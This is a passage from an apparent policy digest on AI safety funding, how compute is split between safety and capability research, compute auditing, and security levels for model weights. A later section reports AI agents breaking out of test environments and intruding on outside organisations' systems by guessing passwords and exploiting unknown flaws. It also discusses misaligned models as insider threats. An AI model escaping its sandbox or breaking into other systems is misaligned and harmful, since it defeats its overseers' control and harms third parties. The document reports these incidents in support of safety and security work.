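Whether a grant recipient already has a team could explain both sets of evidence. Many applicants to the Alignment Project had university posts, colleagues and students, so a grant let them move an existing team onto a new problem. A new institute has to find its staff first. Universities may therefore be able to absorb more money quickly, even while specialised non-profits struggle to hire. Coefficient is trying something similar with an initial $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who is setting up an institute to encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

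### The dangers of fast money

Coefficient approved Tsimerman's grant 12 days after the first conversation. The Alignment Project took more than six months from its call for proposals to its first awards. A typical Coefficient grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, so critics may reasonably ask how many weak projects will get through.

The answer depends on how good the reviewers are and how independently they judge. Suppose each reviewer approves 90% of good proposals and 20% of bad ones, and a grant needs everyone's approval:

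| Reviewers | Good proposals approved | Bad proposals approved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 20% |
| 2 | 81% | 4% |
| 3 | 73% | 0.8% |

In this example, a second reviewer is clearly worth having. A third stops most of the remaining bad grants but loses another eight in a hundred good ones and makes everyone wait longer. In practice, the second reviewer usually relies on the first's investigation and shares many of the same assumptions, so two approvals offer less protection than the table suggests. Deciding quickly is most dangerous for very large grants and unfamiliar subjects, where an outside expert might notice something that colleagues would all miss.

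When researchers are scarce, a weak project wastes money and also occupies people who could have worked on a better one. Rejecting a good project is also a loss, but an invisible one, so a funder that worries about embarrassment will tend to review proposals too much.

Dependence on one funder is a separate danger. Coefficient supplied nearly three-quarters of the digest's total for 2025 and should supply a little over half in 2026. Coefficient itself depends heavily on one couple, Tuna and Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* says other donors contributed over $200 million, out of total giving on all causes that the digest estimates at around $1 billion. If Tuna and Moskovitz changed their minds or lost their fortune, many safety organisations would be in trouble at the same time. Researchers may also learn to propose what they think Coefficient wants to fund, which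 would spread its mistakes across the whole field.

Coefficient is Resolution's only funder so far, though Resolution wants to raise larger sums from several sources once its methods show success. FAR.AI already has several backers and says this protects its independence. That is true only if the backers do not share the same interests, and they include Coefficient and the AI Safety Fund, which gets money from AI companies.

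The new fortunes would make the field less dependent on Coefficient but more dependent on the AI industry. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth rises and falls with the value of OpenAI, so the foundation could lose billions if it paid for research that persuaded governments to restrict OpenAI's models. Anthropic's founders and employees have the same conflict until they sell their shares. This does not show that these donors would interfere with the research they fund, and people who joined an AI company because they feared AI may well be more willing than most funders to support work that could cost them money. Donors could largely remove the conflict by selling their shares early and giving the money to a fund whose managers are free to criticise the company.

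Relying on a company's credits creates a similar but smaller problem. Contracts would help if they guaranteed access for a fixed period, whatever the researchers publish.

A sudden increase in funding can also overwhelm the few organisations able to take it. In *The Flood*, Leicht predicts that newly rich AI employees who want to fund political advocacy will find only a handful of established safety groups in Washington. They could give heavily to those groups and provoke a backlash, or hold off and achieve nothing. Research is less exposed to political backlash, but a donor with $100 million and only two or three credible recipients would face a similar choice. Leicht recommends building a wider range of organisations before the money arrives.

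### The cost of waiting

Organisations need time to hire and plan, however much money they have. Coefficient Giving therefore values money received today more than money received in two years. It thinks AI could transform society within a few years, and it wants the field to be ready for the new philanthropic fortunes if they come.

Suppose a team of 15 researchers can at most double in a year, which is about the rate FAR.AI planned. If it starts growing now, it will have 30, 60 and 120 researchers in the next three years, for a total of 210 researcher-years. If it waits a year, it will have 15, 30 and 60, for a total of 105. The delay halves the work done in those three years, and a bigger budget later can't make up the difference as long as the limit on growth holds.

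The example exaggerates the harm of waiting if transformative AI is further off. No team keeps doubling for ten years, and over a decade a donor who waited would learn which approaches work before spending most of the money. Coefficient is uncertain about how soon transformative AI will arrive, but it thinks most of its grants would be worthwhile even if it arrived much later. That is more convincing for grants that fund training and new institutions, which stay useful for decades, than for grants that pay for this year's computing time.

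A funder that doesn't know how much time is left should pay first for whatever takes longest to develop, especially supervisors and managers, and keep some money for things it can buy quickly. Coefficient has partly done this with Resolution. The base funding lets Resolution start recruiting now, while the other $52 million depends on how the hiring goes and how much compute the new researchers can use.

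## How much computing power should safety research get, and who should give it up?

A research group can rent chips with grant money, but frontier developers control the compute that trains frontier models. Inside these companies, safety teams compete for it with colleagues making the models more capable and with customers using them. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models how to divide compute among these three uses.

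### OpenAI's 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike, to work on controlling superhuman AI. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years. Less than a year later, half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI had never kept the promise. They said its leaders had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips, even though the team's total compute never came close to 20%. Tech Brew, summarising an investigation by The New Yorker, puts the real share at around 1–2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

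Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI folded the team into its wider research, Goldman (2024) reported. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". By August, eight more researchers had left, including co-founder John Schulman, according to a later Fortune article (2024).

The pledge's wording made it hard to enforce. According to Quartz, one source said OpenAI had never settled whether the pledge meant 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year. Even 5% is well above 1–2%, unless OpenAI's compute had more than doubled since the pledge.

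The pledge also covered a fixed amount of compute, which becomes a smaller share as a company grows. If a developer's compute doubles every year, 20% of today's compute is 10% of next year's and 2.5% of the compute it has in three years. OpenAI could have kept the pledge and still left the team with a tiny share by 2026. A pledge of a percentage of current compute, with the figure published every few months, would have been much stronger.

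### What do developers spend now?

Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors asked for more in 2024, calling for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use, as Gan notes.

The best recent figure is far lower. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026, reports that about 6% of the compute the company used for AI research in one week went to safety. *אנתרופיק מציגה*, an article in the Israeli newspaper Globes, dates that week to 13–20 July. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next* puts the share at 12% for research carried out by AI itself.

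Anthropic calls these estimates conservative because it counted work as capability work when it helped safety and capability equally. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that compute is an imperfect measure of effort, since some safety research depends more on people than on chips. One week is also a small sample, and Anthropic's labels for the work were only a best effort.

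OpenAI's 20%, Bengio's third and Anthropic's 6% are shares of different things, so they aren't directly comparable. Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing, which Gan analyses, helps a little with the comparison. Paying customers accounted for at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026. At least 73% went to research, model development, internal use and free users. If research took 70% of all compute, 6% of research compute would be about 4% of the total.

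Less is known about OpenAI. Estimates that Gan cites put research and development at about three-quarters of its compute spending in 2024 and half in 2025, but they do not include a separate figure for safety.

### A model with three uses of compute

Gan's model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate coding and ends when it outperforms the best human experts. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months. A hypothetical developer gives a share *x* of its compute to capability research, *s* to safety research and *i* to customers, so *x* + *s* + *i* = 1. It starts with *x* = 50%, *s* = 5% and *i* = 45%. Safety therefore gets 9% of the developer's research compute, more than Anthropic's 6%.

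Capability, *F*, rises from 0 to 1 at the rate

d*F*/d*t* = *φ*(*F*) × (*xK*)^½

Here *K* is the developer's total compute, which doubles every six months. *φ* is the productivity of research, which rises tenfold over the period because better models do research faster. Because the exponent is ½, a developer that halves its research share still works at 1/√2, or 71%, of its former pace.

Growth in compute shortens the delay from halving capability research. Since compute doubles every six months, its square root doubles every 12, and the research done by month *t* is proportional to 2^(*t*/12) − 1. At full speed, that figure is 1.83 when the developer finishes in month 18. A developer that has halved its capability research share finishes when the figure reaches 1.83 × √2, or 2.59, in month 22.1. The delay is therefore about four months, whereas without growth in compute it would be seven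 and a half.

Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*:

d*S*/d*t* = *σ* × *y*(*s*), where *y*(*s*) = ½ + ½√(*s*/5%)

The constant *σ* is 0.086 a month. At the starting safety share, half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, for example because staff learn from models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share, so a team with four times the compute gets twice as much of this second kind of learning.

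The danger in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Its hazard, the chance per month that this happens if it has not happened already, is

*λ* = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × d*F*/d*t*] × e^(−*S*)

Here *h* is "state risk", the danger of having a model of a given capability around for another month, and *k* is "step risk", the danger of each gain in capability, however quickly it comes. A slower developer spends longer at every level and so faces more state risk but the same step risk. Knowledge reduces both risks, and the hazard halves each time *S* rises by 0.69. If *H* is the hazard added up over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*).

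Customers receive services in proportion to the square root of their compute multiplied by the quality of the model. A regulator chooses the split of compute that makes catastrophe least likely, within two limits. The service budget is the largest loss of services customers may suffer, with later services discounted by 3% a year. Under the deadline, no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival could otherwise overtake.

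### What would a larger share buy?

Suppose safety research's share of compute rises from 5% to 14.77% and all the extra compute comes from customers. The square root of 14.77/5 is 1.72, so *y* rises from 1 to 1.36 and learning speeds up by about 36%. Customers keep 35.23% of compute instead of 45%. The square root of 35.23/45 is 0.885, so they lose 11.5% of their services during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth.

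After 18 months, *S* is 2.11 instead of 1.55. The hazard at that point is 12% of its level with no safety knowledge, compared with 21% at the starting share. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%, and no model is delayed.

The regulator could also ask customers for more. This table keeps capability research at 50% throughout:

| Services customers lose | Steady safety share | Catastrophe, steady share | Catastrophe, best early spending |
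|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 75% | – |
| 11.5% | 15% | 58% | 51% |
| 34.5% | 31% | 41% | 36% |
| 69.1% | 46% | 31% | 30% |

Each further sacrifice of services reduces the risk by less. With a steady share, giving up the first 11.5% of services lowers the probability by 17 points, while going from 34.5% to 69.1% lowers it by only ten. Gan does not say which row to choose, because the regulator in the model takes the service budget as given. That choice depends on how much a society would give up to reduce the risk.

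The same equations give a rough estimate of the effect of applying Bengio's one-third target to compute instead of money. If the extra compute for safety came from customers, capability research would get 50%, safety 25% and customers 25%, and customers would lose about a quarter of their services. If it came from capability research, that share would fall to about 37%, safety would get 18% and customers would keep their 45%. Under the model's assumptions, the developer would then finish about 1.8 months late, even though the target is several times Anthropic's current share.

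### Should customers or capability research pay?

Capability research is, in one respect, a better place to take compute from than customers. At the 14.77% safety share, Gan finds that a percentage point taken from capability research removes 25% more hazard than one taken from customers. Slower progress gives safety researchers more time before each dangerous level of capability arrives, and here this outweighs the longer exposure to state risk.

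But it also delays the finish by 0.11 months, or about three days, so customers wait longer for better models. How much they lose by waiting depends on whether the research chips can serve them afterwards. If the chips can do so at once, the customers' share rises to 95% when capability research ends, and every day of delay postpones a large gain. If the chips or data centres suit only training, their share stays at 45% and they lose much less.

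| | Customers pay | Capability research pays; customers later get 95% | Capability research pays; customers stay at 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services lost per percentage point (index units) | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Hazard removed per index unit lost | 0.084 | 0.062 | 0.111 |

The break-even point is a customer share of 63.5% of the compute after the finish. At that share, finishing would raise services by 34%, since the square root of 63.5/35.2 is 1.34. If customers could use more than 63.5%, taking the extra safety compute from them loses less than taking it from capability research. If they could use less, some should also come from capability research.

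If customers keep 45% of the computing power, the best steady split cuts capability research to 40.7% and gives safety research 14.3%. This lowers the probability of catastrophe only modestly, from 58% to 55%, and the developer finishes a little over a month late. Spending the same budget earlier does more than twice as much good.

### Why should safety spending come early?

The best schedule that Gan found has twelve stages. It starts with more than a third of all compute in safety research and reduces the share to 5% by the time capability is halfway to its endpoint. Customers still lose 11.5% of their services, but the probability of catastrophe falls to 51%. A much simpler schedule lowers it almost as far, to 52%, by giving safety research about 26% of compute until capability is 30% of the way to its endpoint and 5% from then on.

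The "early" part of capability development takes up most of the calendar time because research speeds up as it proceeds. A developer at full speed takes about 12 months to reach the 30% mark and about 15 to reach the halfway mark, then completes the second half in only three months. Three-quarters of the full-speed hazard falls in those three months, so safety knowledge that arrives during them is too late to protect against much of it.

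Customers also lose fewer services if the developer takes compute from them early. By month 18 the developer has eight times as much compute and its models are ten times as good, so the same percentage of compute provides √80, or about nine times, as many services as at the start.

This second reason relies on the model's questionable assumption that learning depends on the share of compute that safety gets, rather than the amount. Researchers therefore learn as much in a month from 5% of a small stock as from 5% of a stock eight times larger. If the part of learning that uses compute grew with the square root of the amount instead, growth in compute would no longer favour early spending, but the quality of the models and the timing of the danger still would.

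Better AI might also make later safety research more productive. Gan calculates that, if productivity rises with capability, the case for early spending could not reverse unless productivity more than tripled over the period.

In earlier economic models by Charles Jones and Leopold Aschenbrenner, by contrast, societies shift resources towards safety as they grow richer and value extra consumption less. Gan's regulator gives a unit of services the same weight at every date, apart from the small discount. That assumption seems reasonable over 18 months but would be harder to defend over decades.

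### Which inputs are judgments, and what reverses the result?

Gan takes the 75%, which nobody has measured, from *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project. The 18 months, the one-year lead over a rival and a 40% chance of catastrophe under much stricter safety rules come from the same scenario. Gan treats the 40% as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start and sets *σ* to match, so the usefulness of safety research is an assumption of the model, not a finding. If the pause lowered the probability of catastrophe only to 50%, the best early spending would leave it at 58% instead of 51%. If the pause lowered it to 30%, the best early spending would leave it at 43%.

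Gan also chose the starting split, the square roots and the tenfold gains in research speed and model quality. The assumed growth in compute has some support, since Anthropic's compute spending doubled about every six months from mid-2025 to mid-2026, but Gan calls this a fast case.

A reader who finds 75% far too high can start from a lower figure. The best early schedule lowers 25% to 14%, and 10% to 5%. In each case it removes about half of the total hazard, and the 63.5% threshold stays the same. The funding advice therefore does not depend on how dangerous the reader thinks AI is overall.

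The reductions depend on the danger ending with the takeoff period, which might happen because AI that is still under control helps to align its successors. In a version where the danger continues, a steady rule with the same service budget leaves the probability of catastrophe at 99%.

The answer on who should pay is easier to overturn. Each of these changes settles it regardless of what happens to the freed chips:

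| If... | then the cheaper source is |
|---|---|
| capability research takes more than 64% of compute at the start | capability research |
| capability research takes less than 42% at the start | customers |
| research pace barely responds to compute (exponent below 0.31) | capability research |
| research pace responds strongly to compute (exponent above 0.85) | customers |
| customers can give up more than about 30% of their services | capability research |
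| the value of extra services falls much faster (a fourth root, not a square root) | capability research |
| safety research is a tenth as productive | customers |

Anthropic's accounts suggest that, on the first of these tests, capability research should give up the computing power. Anthropic spends at least 73% of its compute budget on something other than serving paying customers, and it says that demand has exceeded its capacity, so its customers already get less than they would buy. However, the 73% includes free users and internal use, and research's share could be below 64%. OpenAI's research share was about half in 2025, and the answer for OpenAI depends on the freed chips.

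The exponent is harder to settle. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, which puts the compute exponent close to Gan's ½. But part of the labour is now done by AI agents, which also run on chips. If they did all of it, a cut in research compute could shrink both factors and the combined exponent would approach 1, which favours taking compute from customers. Soni reports that Claude already "leads" 26% of Anthropic's research and development work, so this objection will probably become stronger.

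Evidence on how customers respond to prices supports the opposite answer. Studies that Gan cites find that when the price of using a language model falls by 1%, use rises by only slightly more than 1%. In the economic model, this means the value of extra services falls very quickly, so taking much compute from customers would hurt them badly. These are short-run estimates, and customers may respond more once they have time to build products around cheaper AI.

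A rival would limit how long a developer could delay. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese AI is six or seven months behind, well short of the 12 months that Gan allows. Halving capability research would delay a developer by only about four months, which is still within that lead. ChinaTalk also argues that Chinese developers rely heavily on following American ones, for instance by learning from their models, and would be 13 or 14 months behind without this help. If that is right, an American slowdown would slow them too, and the lead would shrink by less than the delay.

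### Telling safety compute from capability compute

All these rules require someone to decide which work counts as safety research. The White House Accord sets no share of compute for safety, so it doesn't help with this. Anthropic plans its compute as a single pool and does not normally assess it by individual workload.

Gan tests how much it matters if the regulator must set the shares before anyone knows how well safety research works. In ten of the 13 cases considered, safety work does not also make models more capable, and this uncertainty adds at most 0.15 percentage points to catastrophe risk at the 11.5% budget. In the other three it does, and the uncertainty can add up to 5.9 points if customers can use all the freed compute. When safety work also advances capability, it delays progress less and customers lose less, so a regulator who knew this would have given it more compute. The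 safety-capability entanglement that Blomquist and colleagues describe may therefore matter more for setting compute shares than doubts about how productive safety research is.

Outsiders can measure some of this fairly easily. A cloud provider can tell whether a job is training a model or serving users, but the purpose of the training is harder to identify, since similar runs might be used to make a model refuse dangerous requests or write better code.

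Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job, with its owner, chips, running time, code and data. AI systems and people would then sort the jobs, and an outside auditor would check the result. In an invented example of a company's accounts, capability research takes 64% of compute, serving customers 21%, other research 4% and the classifiers that watch for misuse 4%, while 7% sits idle. The company's safety share is 4%, or 8% if the classifiers count as safety.

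Dean and Larsen would count work as capability research if it makes models more capable at all, even when it also makes them safer. Anthropic seems to have used a more generous rule, counting work as capability research when it benefited safety and capabilities equally. Under Dean and Larsen's definition, Anthropic's 6% might well be lower.

Either definition can distort research. If a regulator caps the compute used for capabilities, the strict definition discourages alignment methods that also make models more useful, which are the methods companies are most likely to adopt. If a regulator sets a minimum for safety, a generous definition gives companies a reason to relabel ordinary research as safety research.

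Random checks would catch a good deal of relabelling. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies publish their figures every two weeks or so, with descriptions of perhaps 30 non-capability projects chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If 10% of the compute in that category went to capability research, the chance that none of the 30 projects was mislabelled would be 0.9^30, or about 4%. If only 2% did, the chance would be 55%. These odds assume that an expert could recognise a mislabelled project from its description.

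A company could also hide work by running it on compute it never logged, such as chips rented elsewhere. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every plan to slow AI development therefore needs audited compute accounts, including plans that do not mention compute.

Dean and Larsen think stronger audits could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, the error is larger than the share their example gives to all research other than capability work. The paced version of their example raises that share to 11%, so with the same error the true figure could be anywhere from 5% to 17%.

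An error of this size would matter much less for a cap on capability research. In the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. Gan's equation gives a delay of about nine months if capability research's share falls from 66% to 15%, though the two estimates use different endpoints. Even if the true share under the cap were 21%, it would be less than a third of the original 66%. An auditor could therefore confirm a large cut in capability research long before anyone could confirm a modest rise in safety research, so a regulator who wants an enforceable rule soon should probably start with the cap.

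## Must security come before more capable models?

A cap on capability research restrains only the developer that obeys it. A thief who copies the developer's model weights can run the model on other chips, where neither the cap nor the auditor applies. Some people therefore argue that model security has to come before capability scaling. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A stolen or escaped model is outside every safeguard that its developer operates.
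2. A theft hands a rival the developer's best model and erases the lead that would have allowed the developer to slow down.
3. Strong security takes years to build, and nobody can recall weights that have leaked.
4. A developer should therefore secure a dangerous model's weights before training it, and should start the slowest security work well before that.

The first premise is hard to dispute. The American research organisation RAND pointed out in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that someone who steals a model's weights needs only the chips to run it and knowledge of its design, which they might infer from the weights. At the time, running a leading model cost less than half a cent for about 750 words. The thief could run the model without the developer's filters, monitoring and account bans. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares a stolen model to one that anyone can download,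 but the stolen model may have none of the protections that developers build in before such a release.

The second premise is only partly true. A theft would immediately close the American lead over China for the stolen model. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts that lead at about six and a half months. But the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power, so a Chinese thief could run far fewer copies. The thief also could not learn from the weights alone how to train a better successor. The argument is strongest for models that can automate AI research, because stealing one would also give the thief a research workforce.

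A developer may also never learn that it has lost its lead. RAND reports that most intrusions by the most capable attackers go undiscovered for years. A company that thinks it is six months ahead might spend four months on safety work while its rival is already running a stolen copy of its model.

### RAND's five security levels

How long good security takes depends on the attacker. RAND interviewed 32 experts and defined five levels, each of which includes everything in the levels below it:

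| Level | Whom it should stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, access logs, standard commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks | Weights kept only on servers, tracking of every copy, outside reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Few people with access, software that makes weights hard to copy, two independent layers of defence |
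| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a fully isolated network, only the most trusted suppliers, eight independent layers |

A limit on outgoing data works because frontier models are large. If a model's weights fill two terabytes and the only cable out of the room carries one megabyte a second, copying them out would take 23 days, which gives the guards time to notice. But a service that sends text to a million people at once might need 200 megabytes a second, enough for a thief to copy the weights in under three hours. A model that only staff use is therefore much easier to protect than one with paying customers.

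In 2024, RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve and thought that no off-the-shelf product could protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. A developer could therefore adopt every measure on the SL5 list without knowing whether it was safe.

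The lower security levels do not take years to reach. RAND's report listed several measures that companies could adopt within a year, such as keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access and hiring outside teams to attack the system. New buildings and chips take much longer. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) warns that security features in AI chips need years of development, so a company has to talk to chipmakers while they are still designing the chip. The third premise is therefore true of SL5 and parts of SL4, but not of SL3.

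### Where developers stand now

The Financial Times reported on 5 December 2026 that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below SL3, according to a summary in ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026). The ratings come from two unnamed people. Brianna Rosen, a former US National Security Council official, told the Financial Times that neither company fully meets even SL3, according to the Israeli news site Ynet. Belfield had earlier put every company below SL3, so these two may have improved only a little since then.

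Nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of a closed model's weights by a foreign state. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed theft up to December 2025, and Ynet noted that the new assessments contained no evidence of one by Chinese hackers. This is weak reassurance if skilled intruders usually stay hidden for years. The newsletter *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported breach in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. Unauthorised use of a model is much less serious than theft of its weights, because the developer can cut off the user. But contractors are among the insiders that SL3 is supposed to guard against.

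Most frontier developers already accept that security must come first under some conditions. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that company policies require stronger protection of model weights once a model approaches certain dangerous abilities. But the companies have left much of this requirement undefined. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* says that the policies sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear rules about who decides.

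In an 80,000 Hours podcast, Rob Wiblin suggests that Congress could require companies to protect their model weights from theft before they train more powerful models. He expects support from both parties because he thinks nobody in Congress wants China to have better access to American models than the American government does.

### Security when time is short

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research has asked what a developer should do if AI could replace a top AI researcher by 2027 and the developer would accept no more than three months' delay. Hobbhahn thinks two requirements remain even then: the developer must protect its weights and research secrets at SL4 or higher, and the first AI that greatly speeds up alignment research must not be secretly working against the developer.

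These requirements depend on each other. Hobbhahn wants the developer to use that AI to do about a century's worth of safety research in under a year, before it trains a successor. A thief with the same AI could skip the safety research and train the successor at once, so the developer needs security to have time to do the research while it is still useful.

One reader objected that luck might save a developer that missed a requirement. Hobbhahn agreed that disaster would not be certain, but said the risk would be far above what humanity should accept. A more damaging objection is that SL4, by definition, does not stop the most capable states when a theft is their top priority, and stealing an AI that can automate research would surely be a top priority. Hobbhahn doubts that any company can reach SL5 within two or three years, so the plan may leave the model exposed to those states.

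Josh Clymer, another AI safety researcher, has proposed a different order, in which a developer scales capabilities aggressively while it prepares extreme security. The attraction is that a leading developer has more influence over what happens next, and early models may not be dangerous enough to justify the cost of SL5. The plan works only if the security is ready before the developer builds the first model that a state would do almost anything to steal, or if the developer has enough of a lead to pause until the security is ready.

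The SL5 Task Force, which produced Thiergart and colleagues' draft standard, is doing the preparation that such a plan would need. It wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to. It intends SL5 mainly for a company close to fully automating AI research, which OpenAI expects to achieve by 2028.

If automated research arrives in January 2028 and SL5 in January 2029, the developer must either wait a year or spend that year with a model it cannot protect. A lead of six and a half months would cover only about half the wait. If both arrive in January 2028, there is no gap. Faster capability scaling would bring automated research forward and lengthen the gap, unless better models also sped up the security work.

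The developer also has to foresee the dangerous model six months ahead, because switching on SL5 takes that long. At ARIA, Dalrymple underestimated several frontier models in a row. A developer that made the same mistake would start too late.

But a single developer that stopped scaling now until it reached SL5 would do no better. Even if SL5 were ready at the start of 2028, the developer would wait 13 months, twice the American lead. Unless Chinese developers slowed down too, as ChinaTalk expects, one of them could overtake it with weaker security. Reaching SL5 before scaling any further is therefore realistic only if rivals agree to it or governments make SL5 possible much sooner. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to speed it up.

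### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic has tried a limited version of putting security first. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve its alignment. No security incident prompted the delay, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

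Anthropic had raised the safety and security standards that it must meet before it trains the next generation of models, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It moved pretraining from November to January and would postpone it again if necessary, so the delay is supposed to end only when Anthropic meets the new standards. After OpenAI paused work in the summer, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, similarly said that pacing meant giving developers "enough time" to meet reasonable safety bars, as Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The weakness is that Anthropic largely judges for itself whether it has met its standards.

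Anthropic has used the time to set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It is also replacing software from outside suppliers with its own, which Claude helps to write. Dozens of technical staff had already moved to safety and security projects, and more than 100 others are following.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the delay will hardly slow dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives a median estimate of only two to three days, which the group considers slightly too low. Anthropic has postponed one training run, but its other research continues. The group expects more from a waiting period, in which a company may not use a new model for capability research until some time after training it:

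| Measure | Delay until AI can fully automate AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period, which Anthropic is trying | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day waiting period, which Amodei wants in law | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

These are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, and they assume that the rule applies throughout the period of fast progress. Amodei, by contrast, called six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both could be right, because six weeks is a long time to be without a new product, even if it barely changes when dangerous AI arrives.

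If the delay has only a small effect on capabilities, it does little to slow AI, but it lets developers improve security without losing much progress. A hundred extra people working for six weeks do almost 12 person-years of work. If that sets a developer back three days, it can hardly claim that competition leaves no time for security, at least for work that needs people more than new chips or buildings. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. In a mostly critical review, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz agrees with him that the American lead is long enough for reasonable precautions.

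### When the research itself is dangerous

The security levels mostly concern people breaking in, but in 2026 AI agents also broke out during tests. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google got into the systems of outside organisations, according to a list of incidents in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The methods ranged from guessing passwords to using a previously unknown flaw. In Meta's case, someone had set up the test incorrectly and left the model connected to the internet.

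Many of these tests were safety research, since developers test a model's hacking skills to learn how dangerous it is. Such research needs security before it starts, even if the developer never trains a more capable model. The researchers have to isolate the test network, check that it is isolated, and watch the agents while they work.

A model's good behaviour is a poor substitute for security, because developers run so many tests. Anthropic found break-ins at three organisations when it reviewed 141,000 test runs. A model that goes wrong once in 50,000 runs might look very reliable to a small research group but would still cause several incidents at a large developer.

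Outside testers need the same protection. The startup Irregular was running the Meta test, so a developer with excellent security can still have an accident at a contractor. This supports Resolution's expectation that companies will demand strong security from outside groups. An isolated test network does not require new chips or buildings, so this kind of security need not delay research for long.

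Security against model theft also helps prevent a model from escaping. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned model as a kind of insider threat and say the defences against it overlap substantially with those against foreign states. Their first draft does not yet include measures specific to misaligned AI.

### What secrecy costs

Securing a model's weights does not necessarily protect the methods used to train it. RAND notes that few people need to read the full weights, but many engineers have to know the model's design, and one of them could take it simply by remembering it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to protect such knowledge, identifies 44 ways to steal it, some of which need only a short conversation or a glance at a screen.

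Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, where each researcher learns only what the job requires. Protection against the most capable states could also require isolated buildings and limits on travel, remote work and communication. Staff on wartime weapons projects accepted such rules, but the rules are a heavy burden for a young science in which nobody knows whose idea will matter.

Secrecy already hampers outside evaluators. In a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, a METR staff member describes METR's work on a report about the risk of losing control of AI. The evaluators had to justify each question in advance by linking it to that risk, so they couldn't just ask a company to describe its training process. For months, only a few people at METR could see and discuss all the answers. When they were able to talk to other experts, those experts raised many points the team had missed.

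In the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, the United States and China develop superintelligence slowly under a joint agreement. The plan calls for model security but rejects the wider secrecy that often comes with it. It would make all AI research public, including training code and experimental results, so that outsiders could find dangerous practices and governments could easily see whether a company had stopped them. The model weights would stay secret, even from the researchers.

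With this openness, companies would give up extremely valuable trade secrets and the United States would give up much of its lead, which security is supposed to protect. Losing the lead may not matter under a working agreement, because nobody would need one in order to slow down. Without an agreement, publishing everything would help rivals in much the same way as a theft. The right amount of secrecy about research therefore depends on whether an agreement exists, but the case for protecting weights applies either way.

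Before any deal, developers could reduce the damage by sharing more with a few trusted outsiders. Embedded evaluators can see training methods without making them public, though they still can't discuss what they learn with the wider field. Protecting weights also hinders some safety research. Under the draft SL5 standard, anyone who studies a model's internals has to work in an isolated enclave, where every program needs testing and approval before it can run. That would slow interpretability research much more than research that only involves asking the model questions.

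### A pause also leaves something to guard

Tom Davidson raises a different problem in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. Plan A would pause progress in AI software from about 2030 but let the world keep building chips. If the agreement then collapsed, someone could use the accumulated compute to improve AI far faster than was possible before the pause. There would also be many more chips on which to run a stolen or escaped model.

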